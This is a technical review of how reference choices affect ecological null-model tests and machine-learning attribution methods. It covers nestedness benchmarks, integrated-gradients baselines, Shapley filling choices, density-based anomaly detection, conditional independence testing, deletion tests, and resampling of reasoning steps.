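N0 counts the absences of species from islands richer than the poorest one they occupy, and N1 counts their presences on islands poorer than the richest one they occupy. The first row gives almost no evidence that nestedness is common, because complete shuffling flagged an even larger share of the random tables. That share includes tables that were less nested than the shuffled ones as well as tables that were more nested. The method in the last row gives few false alarms but misses most of the nested tables. With another index, which counts the misplaced entries that must change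 to make the table perfectly nested, fixing both totals detected only 2% of the nested tables.

Those misses are errors if the test is meant to detect whether a table is nested, but not if it is meant to detect whether anything besides species abundance and the number of species at each site made it nested. Ulrich and Gotelli made the nested tables by drawing individuals at random from a community in which some species were much more abundant than others, until each site had a preset number of species. The tables are therefore nested even though no species died out in any particular order.

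Gotelli and Ulrich acknowledge that adding constraints reduces false alarms but causes more missed effects, and they prefer to control false alarms. One reason is that most ecologists would not accept a biological explanation for a pattern that a simple random model reproduces without it. They also point out that caution is sensible because the data are nearly always observational and often consist of the table alone. These are good reasons for anyone who wants to claim that a mechanism exists, but they don't help someone who wants to claim that it is absent, since even the best index had only 41% power with both totals fixed.

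Ulrich and Gotelli treated 13% and 42% as bounds on the true share of nested tables. One can also correct each figure for the test's errors by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. This gives (13 − 7) / (41 − 7), or about 18%, and (42 − 19) / (76 − 19), or about 40%. The two estimates should agree if the artificial tables resemble the real ones. Sampling error could explain part of the gap, but the tests may also have different error rates on real tables than on artificial ones.

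### What the test tables assume

Molina and Stone (2020), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, object to the whole approach. By definition, a test at the 5% level flags 5% of the tables that its own null model generates. If it flags 70% of the tables made by another random procedure, it has correctly detected the difference. Molina and Stone conclude that what Gotelli and Ulrich called a false-positive rate is the test's power to distinguish two kinds of randomness, and that choosing the test with the lowest rate favors less sensitive tests.

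They also argue that the method is circular. If the procedure that made the random test tables were itself tested as a null model, it would flag exactly the expected share of its own tables, which would give it an unfair advantage over the others. Researchers who already believe that this procedure best describes nature without competition should use it and ignore the other null models, while those who don't believe this have no reason to judge the other models by it.

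Gotelli's results from 2000 support this. Complete shuffling was one of the nine procedures tested, and it also produced one of the four kinds of random table. It should have flagged only about 10% of the tables it produced. With the C-score it flagged 76% of the random tables on average, which implies that it flagged about 98% of the other three kinds. If Gotelli had made all the random tables by complete shuffling, the procedure would have looked faultless. Three of the four kinds kept the species totals, which favored shuffles that also keep them.

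Even so, the objection does not justify complete shuffling. Real species differ in how common they are for many reasons besides competition, and an ecologist who uses complete shuffling will often mistake those differences for an effect of one species on another. The test tables revealed this fault, whatever one calls the resulting number. They are much less useful for ranking the null models that pass, because the ranking depends on which tables researchers choose to make. Gotelli and Ulrich themselves wrote in 2012 that the procedure is not foolproof and that its results depend on how researchers generate the artificial tables.

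Larger tables make the problem worse. In their 2011 paper, Gotelli and Ulrich discuss a finding by Tom Fayle and Andrea Manica that swapping with both totals fixed wrongly flags more than 30% of large random tables. They also cite their own earlier estimate of 20% for tables with more than 2,500 cells. The full Bismarck table has 6,150 cells. Gotelli and Ulrich explain that with enough data, a test will reject any null model except the one that generated the table. So a small mismatch between the reference and reality that is harmless in a table of 17 finches can produce a significant result in a larger table.

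Molina and Stone recommend choosing the null model from knowledge of the place and its species. For instance, whether to fix the island totals depends on whether there is an ecological reason for some islands to hold more species. Researchers can then relax one assumption at a time, such as by letting the species totals vary by the amount expected from survey errors, and see how the error rate changes. Field studies still rely on the older error rates. *Taxon‐dependent effects of dispersal limitation versus environmental filters on bryophyte assemblages*, a study of mosses and their relatives on islands, especially recommends the two null models that keep species totals exactly, because Gotelli found that they resist false positives.

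### Chance as the hypothesis to beat

Connor and Simberloff held that ecologists must reject chance before proposing competition as an explanation. Zhang (2020), in *The use and limitations of null-model-based hypothesis testing*, argues that chance should not have this priority. Simplicity, the usual reason for favoring chance, supports it only if there is reason to think the simpler explanation is more likely to be true in the case at hand. Many ecologists think it very unlikely that birds colonize islands purely at random.

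Zhang also rejects Connor and Simberloff's 1983 proposal that a null model can stand in for a control group. In a drug trial, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average except for the drug. A real archipelago differs from a shuffled table not only in competition but in many other ways, including how well each species flies and which habitats it needs. A proper control would be an archipelago where the same birds live without competing, but no such archipelago exists.

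Without a known answer to check against, neither outcome of the test shows whether competition affected which species live on which islands. Competition drives related species onto different islands, but their similar ability to cross water leads them to the same ones. These two effects could cancel out, leaving a table of species and islands that looks random even though competition is strong. If the table does not look random, predators, parasites or habitat could be responsible instead. Zhang also objects that the test compares many simulated archipelagos with a single real one. This objection is weaker, because a randomization test needs only one observed value to produce a valid p-value for its own null hypothesis.

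Zhang still sees one use for null models, which is to challenge common sense. If a random model reproduces a pattern that seemed to require competition, the pattern alone is not enough evidence for competition. Connor and Simberloff had accepted a similar view by 1983. In machine learning, a developer can sometimes supply the missing control by training a counterfactual model.

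## What can be proved about the choice of reference

Ecologists had to test their null models on artificial tables because nobody knows what process put the birds on the islands. A machine-learning model, by contrast, is a known function, so researchers can work out exactly how its scores change with the reference. In a few cases they have also proved that no method of a certain kind can work. Most disputes about these proofs are over whether their assumptions fit the question being asked.

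### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients is an input-attribution method introduced by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It starts at a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the real input x. At each point on the line it takes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as a feature increases. The score of a feature is its average gradient along the line times the distance the feature has moved:

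score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The gradient at the real input alone would be simpler to compute but can miss obvious effects. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so this method would attribute none of the rise to x.

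Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness, meaning that its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus if f is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, which is true of most neural networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives a score's size and sign their meaning. That meaning is relative to the baseline, because the baseline determines the total that the scores add up to.

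For example, f = 2a + b outputs 3 at the input a = 1, b = 1. The gradient is 2 for a and 1 for b everywhere, so each feature's score is its gradient times its distance from the baseline.

| Baseline (a, b) | Output at the baseline | Score of a | Score of b | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (0.9, 0) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| (0.5, −1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

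Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0) reverses the ranking, although the model and input are the same and completeness holds for both baselines. With the baseline (1, 0), feature a scores zero, as does any feature that already has its baseline value, however heavily the model relies on it.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the whole output. The baseline (0.5, −1) meets this condition exactly and still ranks b above a. They also say a baseline should carry no signal. Someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", but with that picture as the baseline, the scores would partly reflect the microscope. They suggest a black image for object recognition and an all-zero vector for text, but note that an image of random noise also contains no objects and that the zero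 vector corresponds to no real text. Zero is even less realistic in a table of people's heights and weights, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zero baseline there can produce counterintuitive scores.

A uniqueness theorem also shows that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, integrated gradients is the only one that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. The theorem determines the path, a straight line, but not the baseline. Uniqueness also fails if methods may average over several paths. Suppose the output is the smaller of a and b, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the full score of 1 to a, because a is the smaller number all along the line. Raising one feature at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature 0.5.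 Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

### Shapley values and the missing features

That second method computes Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. In attribution, the features are the players. They join one at a time in a random order, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change when it joins. With n features, this is

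score of feature i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known.

Shapley's division is the only one that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, which is the usual argument for using it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the theorem applies only once someone has chosen v. To compute v(S), the user has to fill in the features that are not in S, and the two main ways of doing so are:

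- Independent filling draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones. The literature calls the results marginal or interventional Shapley values.
- Conditional filling draws them only from cases that match the known features. The results are called conditional or observational Shapley values.

Suppose a model outputs f = a and ignores b, which is an exact copy of a. Both are 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half, and the input to explain is a = b = 1.

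| Known features | Average output, independent filling | Average output, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

With independent filling, a adds 0.5 in either order and b adds nothing, so the scores are (0.5, 0). With conditional filling, whichever feature joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are (0.25, 0.25).

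Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue for independent filling. A program's inputs cause its output, so they ask what would happen if someone set an input by hand. Setting b by hand doesn't change a, whereas observing b also reveals a. Conditional filling therefore makes two errors when the question is which inputs the model uses. It gives b credit for a nuisance difference, because a becomes known along with b. It also halves a's credit, because in one of the two orders b has already revealed a, which makes the reference over-constrained.

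This happens with real data too. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, seven of which had a coefficient of zero. Conditional filling still gave those seven features nonzero scores. They also found that the method is fragile when estimated directly from the training data. If none of a patient's measurements occurs in any other patient, the only matching case is the patient, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and all ten features get the same score. Treating similar values as matches reduces the problem, but then the scores depend on how similar the values must be.

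The main argument for conditional filling, made in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), is that independent filling runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as a = 1 with b = 0. Training does little to control what a model does with such inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels as dogs. Blacking out pixels will then distort the explanation of a real dog picture.

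The distortion can be very large. Suppose a second model computes 11a − 10b. Since b always equals a, it gives the same output as f = a on every real case. Independent filling scores it (5.5, −5), while conditional filling still gives (0.25, 0.25). *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this distortion in 2020. They took models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, and changed their outputs only on unrealistic inputs. Independent filling then gave the sensitive feature no credit.

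Both objections arise because f = a and f = b differ only on cases that cannot occur. Conditional scores exclude those cases and so are the same for both models, while independent scores can distinguish the models only by including them. Training might produce either model, since both fit the data equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. In this example, a faithful ranking puts a first for f = a and b first for f = b, so it changes if retraining produces the other model. A stable ranking has to misdescribe one of the models or leave a and b tied.

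Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application, and they give an example for each side. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default. They replaced each applicant's features with average values, in order from the highest score to the lowest. The predicted risk fell much faster when the scores came from independent filling than when they came from conditional filling. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional filling ranked more of the 40 genes near the top, because it shared credit with genes the model did not use.

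The gene experiment is better evidence than the loan experiment, in which independent filling was certain to do better. For a linear model, the independent score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly the change that the loan experiment measured. The loan example still shows that independent filling suits an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses race directly. To find out whether the model relies on race through correlated features, Chen and colleagues suggest conditional filling, which can score a feature that the developer deliberately left out.

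Neither option fits an applicant whose debt-to-income ratio would fall if they got a raise. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) handles such cases by letting a change in one feature alter the features it affects, which requires knowing what causes what. *RelShap* (2026) analyzes a linear model in which one feature is computed from another. In that model, accounting for the one-way dependence moves half of the computed feature's score to its source.

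The dispute between conditional and independent filling remains open. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only conditional filling is consistent with the axioms of probability, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls it standard. Yet *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, default to independent filling. Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), notes that in general the two agree only when the features are independent.

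### Why low density does not define an anomaly

Many anomaly detectors estimate the probability density of normal data and flag cases where it is low. Density is probability per unit of measurement, so it depends on the scale used to record the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that such a detector can fail for this reason even if it uses the true density.

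Suppose a quantity X lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so small values are rare. An analyst could just as well record X² or X⁴, since either can be converted back to X. Where the new scale stretches a range of values, the same probability covers a greater length, so the density falls. The new density is the old one divided by the slope of the conversion from X to the new scale.

| Recorded quantity | Density | At x = 0.2 | At x = 0.9 | Least dense 5% of cases |
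|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2x | 0.4 | 1.8 | x below 0.22 |
| X² | 2x / 2x = 1 | 1 | 1 | none, all equal |
| X⁴ | 2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²) | 12.5 | 0.62 | x above 0.97 |

A detector that works with X flags the smallest values, while one that works with X⁴ flags the largest, even though both have the same information about the same cases.

Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, relabeling the data continuously and reversibly should not change which cases are anomalies. They then prove two results about densities that are positive throughout a convex region (one with no holes or dents). First, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a relabeling can make the density equal to that score, so relabeling can change the ranking of cases by density to almost any order. Second, in two or more dimensions, a relabeling can swap the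 densities of any two chosen points and leave the overall distribution unchanged. A developer who trains a network to convert images into a standard bell-shaped distribution therefore cannot be sure that the anomalies will land in its tails.

One could reject the principle and argue that one scale is right, perhaps because distances on it match the differences that matter to people. The proofs allow for this, but the detector then depends on that judgment as well as on the density. In practice, developers seldom justify their choice of scale. Le Lan and Dinh concede that hardly anyone distorts data to fool a detector, but cameras and image formats transform data for reasons unrelated to anomalies.

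They recommend dividing the density of normal data by a second, background density. Changing the scale divides both densities by the same slope, so their ratio stays the same. For example, if normal data has density 2x on [0, 1] and the background is uniform there, the ratio is 2x. In terms of X⁴, the densities become 1/(2x²) and 1/(4x³), and the ratio is still 2x. The background is a reference distribution, and choosing one means guessing how anomalies are distributed. Using density alone also involves such a guess, because it is equivalent to assuming a uniform background on whatever scale the data came in.

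The proofs apply only to continuous data. Language models assign probabilities to discrete tokens, and renaming a token does not change its probability. But the probabilities do depend on how text is divided into tokens and whether two forms of a word are counted as one. The proofs also cannot explain why a particular detector fails in practice. For example, image models trained on one standard dataset often fail to flag images from another, which some researchers blame on poor density estimates.

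### Testing for dependence with other things held fixed

An auditor might ask whether a model gives higher scores to documents from its training data than to equally difficult documents it never saw. If it does not, a document's score and its membership in the training data are conditionally independent given its difficulty. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that no test can reliably detect violations of this independence if difficulty is continuous and the test must keep its false-positive rate at or below 5% under every distribution where the independence holds. Such a test has at most a 5% chance of detecting any dependence that does exist, however large the sample, so it does no better than flagging 5% of cases at random.

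The proof hides one variable in the distant digits of another. Suppose a document has a difficulty of 0.4271 and a score of 0.83. Changing the difficulty to 0.427183 barely alters it, but the last two digits now record the score. Anyone who knows the new difficulty already knows the score, so the score can add nothing about membership, and conditional independence holds. If a test detects dependence in the original data, one can hide the score far enough along that the test also flags the altered data, which is a false positive. (The actual proof uses binary digits and adds a little noise.)

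Tests of plain independence do not have this problem. An auditor who does not need to hold difficulty fixed can shuffle the membership labels and compare the real result with the shuffled ones. When difficulty does matter, the auditor must rule out some possible relationships in advance, and there are several ways to do so:

- If the variable to hold fixed takes only a few values, the auditor can test within each one. Sorting a continuous difficulty into bands is not equivalent, because documents in the same band still differ.
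- If the auditor knows the probability of membership at each difficulty, a valid test exists. A developer who flipped a coin for each document, as in the thought experiment by Zhang and colleagues, would know that it is always 50%.
- If regressions can predict both score and membership well from difficulty, the auditor can check whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. This is the test that Shah and Peters propose.

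The regressions need not be very accurate. Apart from some milder conditions, the product of their mean squared errors has to shrink faster than one over the sample size. With 10,000 documents, mean squared errors well below 0.01 each would be about right. But the test only detects dependence that shows up as a correlation between the regressions' errors. If the regressions are poor, the test's false-positive rate can also be wrong.

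### What attribution scores cannot reveal about nearby inputs

Someone who knows the model can compute its attribution scores exactly, but may still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a feature's score reveals how the output would respond to a modest change in that feature. A rejected loan applicant might want to know this about income, for example. Here are three models with a single feature, all with the baseline 0 and the input 1:

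| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| f = 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| f = 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Completeness forces the score to be 1 in each case, so the score cannot tell the applicant whether more income would help.

The general theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with independent filling meet this condition. Conditional filling does not, since it gave 0.25 to a feature that contributed nothing. The theorem also assumes that the feature is continuous, that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range of interest, and that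 the possible models include functions made of straight pieces outside that range, as they do for common neural networks.

Under these assumptions, no rule based only on the scores can reliably distinguish any two behaviors near the input. Any such rule's true-positive rate on the worst model with one behavior is no higher than its false-positive rate on the worst model with the other. The scores might be more informative for networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, both methods were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at inputs near the real one sometimes did much better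 on tabular data, but not on images.

Attribution scores correctly divide the difference between the output and its value at the baseline, and the theorem shows only that this division does not answer questions about nearby inputs. Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. People do use scores to answer questions about nearby inputs. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

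For a linear model, the attribution scores do show how the output responds to a feature, and for any smooth model, the gradient shows this for small enough changes. For larger changes, the user can change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many runs are enough when there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of the feature, and the user is looking for an effect of at least 0.1 somewhere within one unit. Each randomly chosen value then has a 20% chance of revealing such an effect, so 20 runs miss it about 1% of the time, with no false positives. The theorem about attribution scores still holds for models within this limit, so knowing the limit does not make the scores reliable.

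The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in output when the features change by 5%. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so a user testing one this way still has to choose which few pixels to change and what to replace them with.

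## Input attributions recomputed with different baselines

To see how much a baseline matters, a researcher can keep the model and the input, change only the baseline, and compute the scores again. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, examined the choice for image classifiers, and the assumptions behind each option, when there was still little research on it. These are the common baselines:

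| Baseline | What stands in for a feature | Question the scores answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, which is black in an image | Why this output rather than the output for a black image? |
| Mean | The feature's average value | Why this output rather than the output for an average input? |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the same image | What did the fine detail add? |
| Noise | Random values, or the real values with noise added | Why this output rather than the output for a scrambled input? |
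| Training set | Values from many real inputs, with the scores averaged | Why does this output differ from the model's average output? |
| Comparison group | Values from real inputs that share some trait | Why does this output differ from the average for that group? |

Using the mean input as the baseline can give different scores from using the whole training set. Suppose a feature is −1 in half of the data and 1 in the other half, and the model outputs the feature's square. The mean input is 0, so with the mean as baseline, an input of 1 gets a score of 1 − 0 = 1. With the training set as baseline, the score is 1 − 1 = 0, because the model outputs 1 for every input in the data.

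### A patient and a map of temperatures

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, trained a neural network on US health-survey data to predict who would die within fifteen years. They explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man using two baselines. When the baseline was the general population, his age and sex received much of the credit. When it was other older men, his sex received no credit, his age received less, and his physical activity received much more.

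Sex gets zero attribution with the second group as the baseline because everyone in it is male, so replacing the patient's sex with theirs never changes the output. Activity gets a larger attribution because the patient is active and older people are less active than the general population. For example, if the patient scores 6 on an invented activity scale, the population averages 5 and older men average 3, activity's attribution in a linear model triples because the patient's difference from the average grows from 1 to 3.

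Both explanations are correct, but Chen, Lundberg and Lee think epidemiologists would rarely want the first. They recommend forming comparison groups from meaningful traits that people cannot change, such as age and sex, and they used a clustering algorithm to find eight such groups. This is sensible for a doctor looking for something the patient could do differently, but it would be a serious mistake in an audit of a lender for discrimination. If the auditor compares a rejected woman only with other women, her sex gets a score of zero however heavily the model relies on it.

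Higgs and colleagues describe a similar case from climate science, a 2023 study by Mamalakis and colleagues. Its network took a map of one year's temperatures and estimated the global average. The researchers explained the estimate for 2022 with three baselines:

| Baseline | Question | What the scores highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | Why 15.4°C rather than 0°C? | The tropics and subtropics |
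| Average map for 1850–1880 | Why was 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period? | Land and midlatitude oceans |
| Map for 2025 | Why was 2022 cooler than 2025 by 0.3°C? | Little, with no sign of El Niño |

Integrated gradients and an approximation of Shapley values gave almost identical results when they shared a baseline, so in this study the choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice between the two methods. This will not always be true, as the earlier example with the smaller of a and b showed.

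### A forecast with known equations

The patient and climate studies had no independent standard for checking the attribution scores, but Higgs and colleagues studied a small chaotic system whose equations provide one. The system, Lorenz-63, is a simplified model of convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Its state consists of three numbers, x, y and z, which trace a butterfly-shaped path called an attractor. The network forecasts the state a quarter of a time unit ahead with a typical error of less than 1%.

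The attribution methods fall into three families:

- Saliency is the gradient alone, with no baseline.
- Input×gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value, which amounts to a baseline of zero. The family also includes layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer.
- Integrated gradients and Shapley values here use the system's average state as their baseline.

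Higgs and colleagues compared each method's scores at 500 points on the attractor with references they computed by applying each family's formula to the true equations. The sizes of a method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for its family, except for a variant of relevance propagation that ignores negative contributions. With a mismatched reference, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. The signs of the scores were less affected, agreeing in 90% to 100% of cases with the matching reference and in 65% to 76% with a mismatched one.

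These families differ in their formulas as well as their baselines, so the baseline does not explain the whole gap. Its effect is clearer in input×gradient, where the baseline depends on how the analyst prepares the data. In the original units, the baseline is x = y = z = 0, so the scores explain the difference from a state that lies off the attractor and that the system never visits. Many analysts first standardize each variable by subtracting its average, which makes the average zero. If z is 25 and its average is 24, the score of z is 25 times the gradient before this step and 1 times the gradient after it. An analyst could standardize the data without realizing that this affects the explanation.

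The network's attribution scores agreed least with the physics where its forecasts were most accurate. On the two wings of the butterfly, small errors grow slowly, so a network can forecast well even if it responds to its inputs in the wrong way. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that an attribution is physically realistic. A mismatch with the physics also doesn't necessarily mean the attribution method is wrong, since it may be correctly describing a network that has learned the wrong relationships.

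### Deletion and insertion tests

Most models have no known equations to check attributions against, so researchers often compare attribution methods with a deletion test. They replace an image's pixels with baseline values, starting with the highest-scoring pixels, and record the model's output after each step. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, so a lower total across the steps is better. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of baseline values and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a higher total is better.

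In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test with eleven baselines on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images. Some baselines added noise, some used a single value such as zero or the mean, some averaged or shuffled nearby pixels, and some kept only part of the image's frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline, both on ResNet50 and on a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

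This can happen even in a model with two features. Let the output be 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5. Saliency ranks a first because the gradients are 3 for a and 1 for b, but input×gradient ranks b first because the scores are 3 for a and 5 for b.

| Replacement in the test | Outputs if a goes first | Outputs if b goes first | Method with the lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5, then 0 (total 5) | 3, then 0 (total 3) | Input×gradient |
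| The real value minus 0.5 | 6.5, then 6 (total 12.5) | 7.5, then 6 (total 13.5) | Saliency |

In a linear model, setting a feature to zero removes its coefficient times its value from the output, which is its input×gradient score. Lowering each feature by the same amount changes the output in proportion to the feature's coefficient, which is its saliency score. Each test therefore favors the method whose scores match the changes it measures.

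Picard and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. With a zero baseline, input×gradient, integrated gradients and two methods that hide parts of the image, occlusion and RISE, get the best possible deletion score. With noise drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and added to each pixel, they conclude that the best score goes to saliency and to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. This second result has a sign error. The noise averages +0.5, so adding it to a pixel with a positive coefficient raises the output on average, and the reverse of the saliency ranking gets the lowest total. Their conclusion would be correct if the noise were subtracted. Their main point holds either way, because the best order under noise depends only on the coefficients, while under a zero baseline it also depends on the pixel values.

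The same problem limits other evaluations. Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested their explanations for older men by replacing features with their averages among older men, and scores computed against older men did better than scores computed against the general population. This helps confirm that the scores measure what they were intended to measure, but it isn't evidence that older men are a better baseline for anyone else.

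Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, compared baselines on five tabular data sets with four attribution methods. They replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. No baseline was best in every case. Random values drawn evenly from a feature's range often did little better than the expected result of a random ranking, although the same baseline had been competitive on images in the study by Sturmfels and colleagues. Constant values and samples of training data were among the better choices. These two may have been more similar than they sound, because the researchers had standardized the continuous features, which makes zero the average. For a feature that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, zero is one of the categories, so it cannot stand for missing information. The comparison also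 depends on the random noise used to replace features, which is itself a baseline.

Picard and colleagues found that insertion test rankings hardly changed with the baseline on ResNet50, but this may not make insertion tests more reliable. An insertion test begins with images unlike any in the training data, and about 80% of the score accumulates while the images are still that unusual, as measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. A method therefore does well if it quickly brings the image closer to the training data in that representation, whichever baseline it started from. In deletion tests, most of the score comes from images closer to the training data. Another group had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a stable ranking, but Picard and colleagues tried ten baselines and found that this combined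 score also varied.

They argue that a good baseline should remove information without producing unnatural images, and none of the standard ones did both well. Filling the gap with realistic content from an image generator does not solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If the test deletes the snow, the generator uses the rest of the image to fill the gap with more snow, so the classifier's output barely changes and the snow seems unimportant. This reference is over-constrained because the replacement contains the information that the test should remove.

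Picard and colleagues instead searched for an image that produces zero activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This image achieved a better trade-off than the standard baselines, but the search may not find the best one. Each network also needs its own image, which complicates comparisons between networks.

### Sentences that the model could have written instead

Replacing part of a text raises the same problem. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a researcher may want to know which sentences the answer depends on. Deleting a sentence can leave text that the model would never have written, such as a later step that uses a number that doesn't appear earlier. Deletion can also understate a sentence's importance. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting single steps was uninformative because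 the model could recover the answer from the remaining steps.

A language model can supply a more natural alternative, because it can return to the point just before the sentence and write a new continuation. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this method, called resampling, on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the procedure was:

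1. Keep everything up to and including the sentence, let the model finish 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Keep everything before the sentence, let the model finish 100 times from there, and record those answers.
3. From the second set, keep only the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning, as judged by a program that measures similarity between sentences.
4. Measure how far the two distributions of answers differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

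An older approach interrupts the model before and after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Sentences that carry out calculations mattered most under that approach, while sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step mattered most under resampling.

Forced answers and resampling can disagree because forced answers measure what the model can conclude from the text so far, while resampling measures where the text is likely to lead. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first headed toward 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and resampling showed that its chance of finishing correctly rose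 sharply from there. Forced answers did not show this increase, because at that point the model had a plan but had not yet done the calculation.

The third step of the procedure also changes the reference. Suppose 95 of 100 new continuations restate the original sentence's point and reach the right answer, while the other five do something else and fail. Without the filter, the sentence raises the success rate from 95% to 100%, a gain of 5 points. The filter keeps only the five continuations that differ, so the sentence now raises the rate from 0% to 100%. But the 0% comes from only five runs, and the true rate could be as high as 45%.

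Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) leave out the filter in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* and define a step's importance as the change in the probability of the final answer when the model adds that step. In one geometry solution, a sentence in which the model suspected an error in a point's coordinates raised this probability from about 52% to 94%, while a similar-looking sentence about rechecking the setup did not change it. In one small model's solutions, only about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 points.

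By this measure, a logically necessary step can score zero if the model would almost certainly have taken it anyway. Du and colleagues consider this correct because such a step does not change where the model is heading. It is correct for finding turning points. But the unfiltered reference is too constrained for testing whether the answer relied on the step's content, because most of the alternatives contain the same content.

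### Edits that the model ignores or undoes

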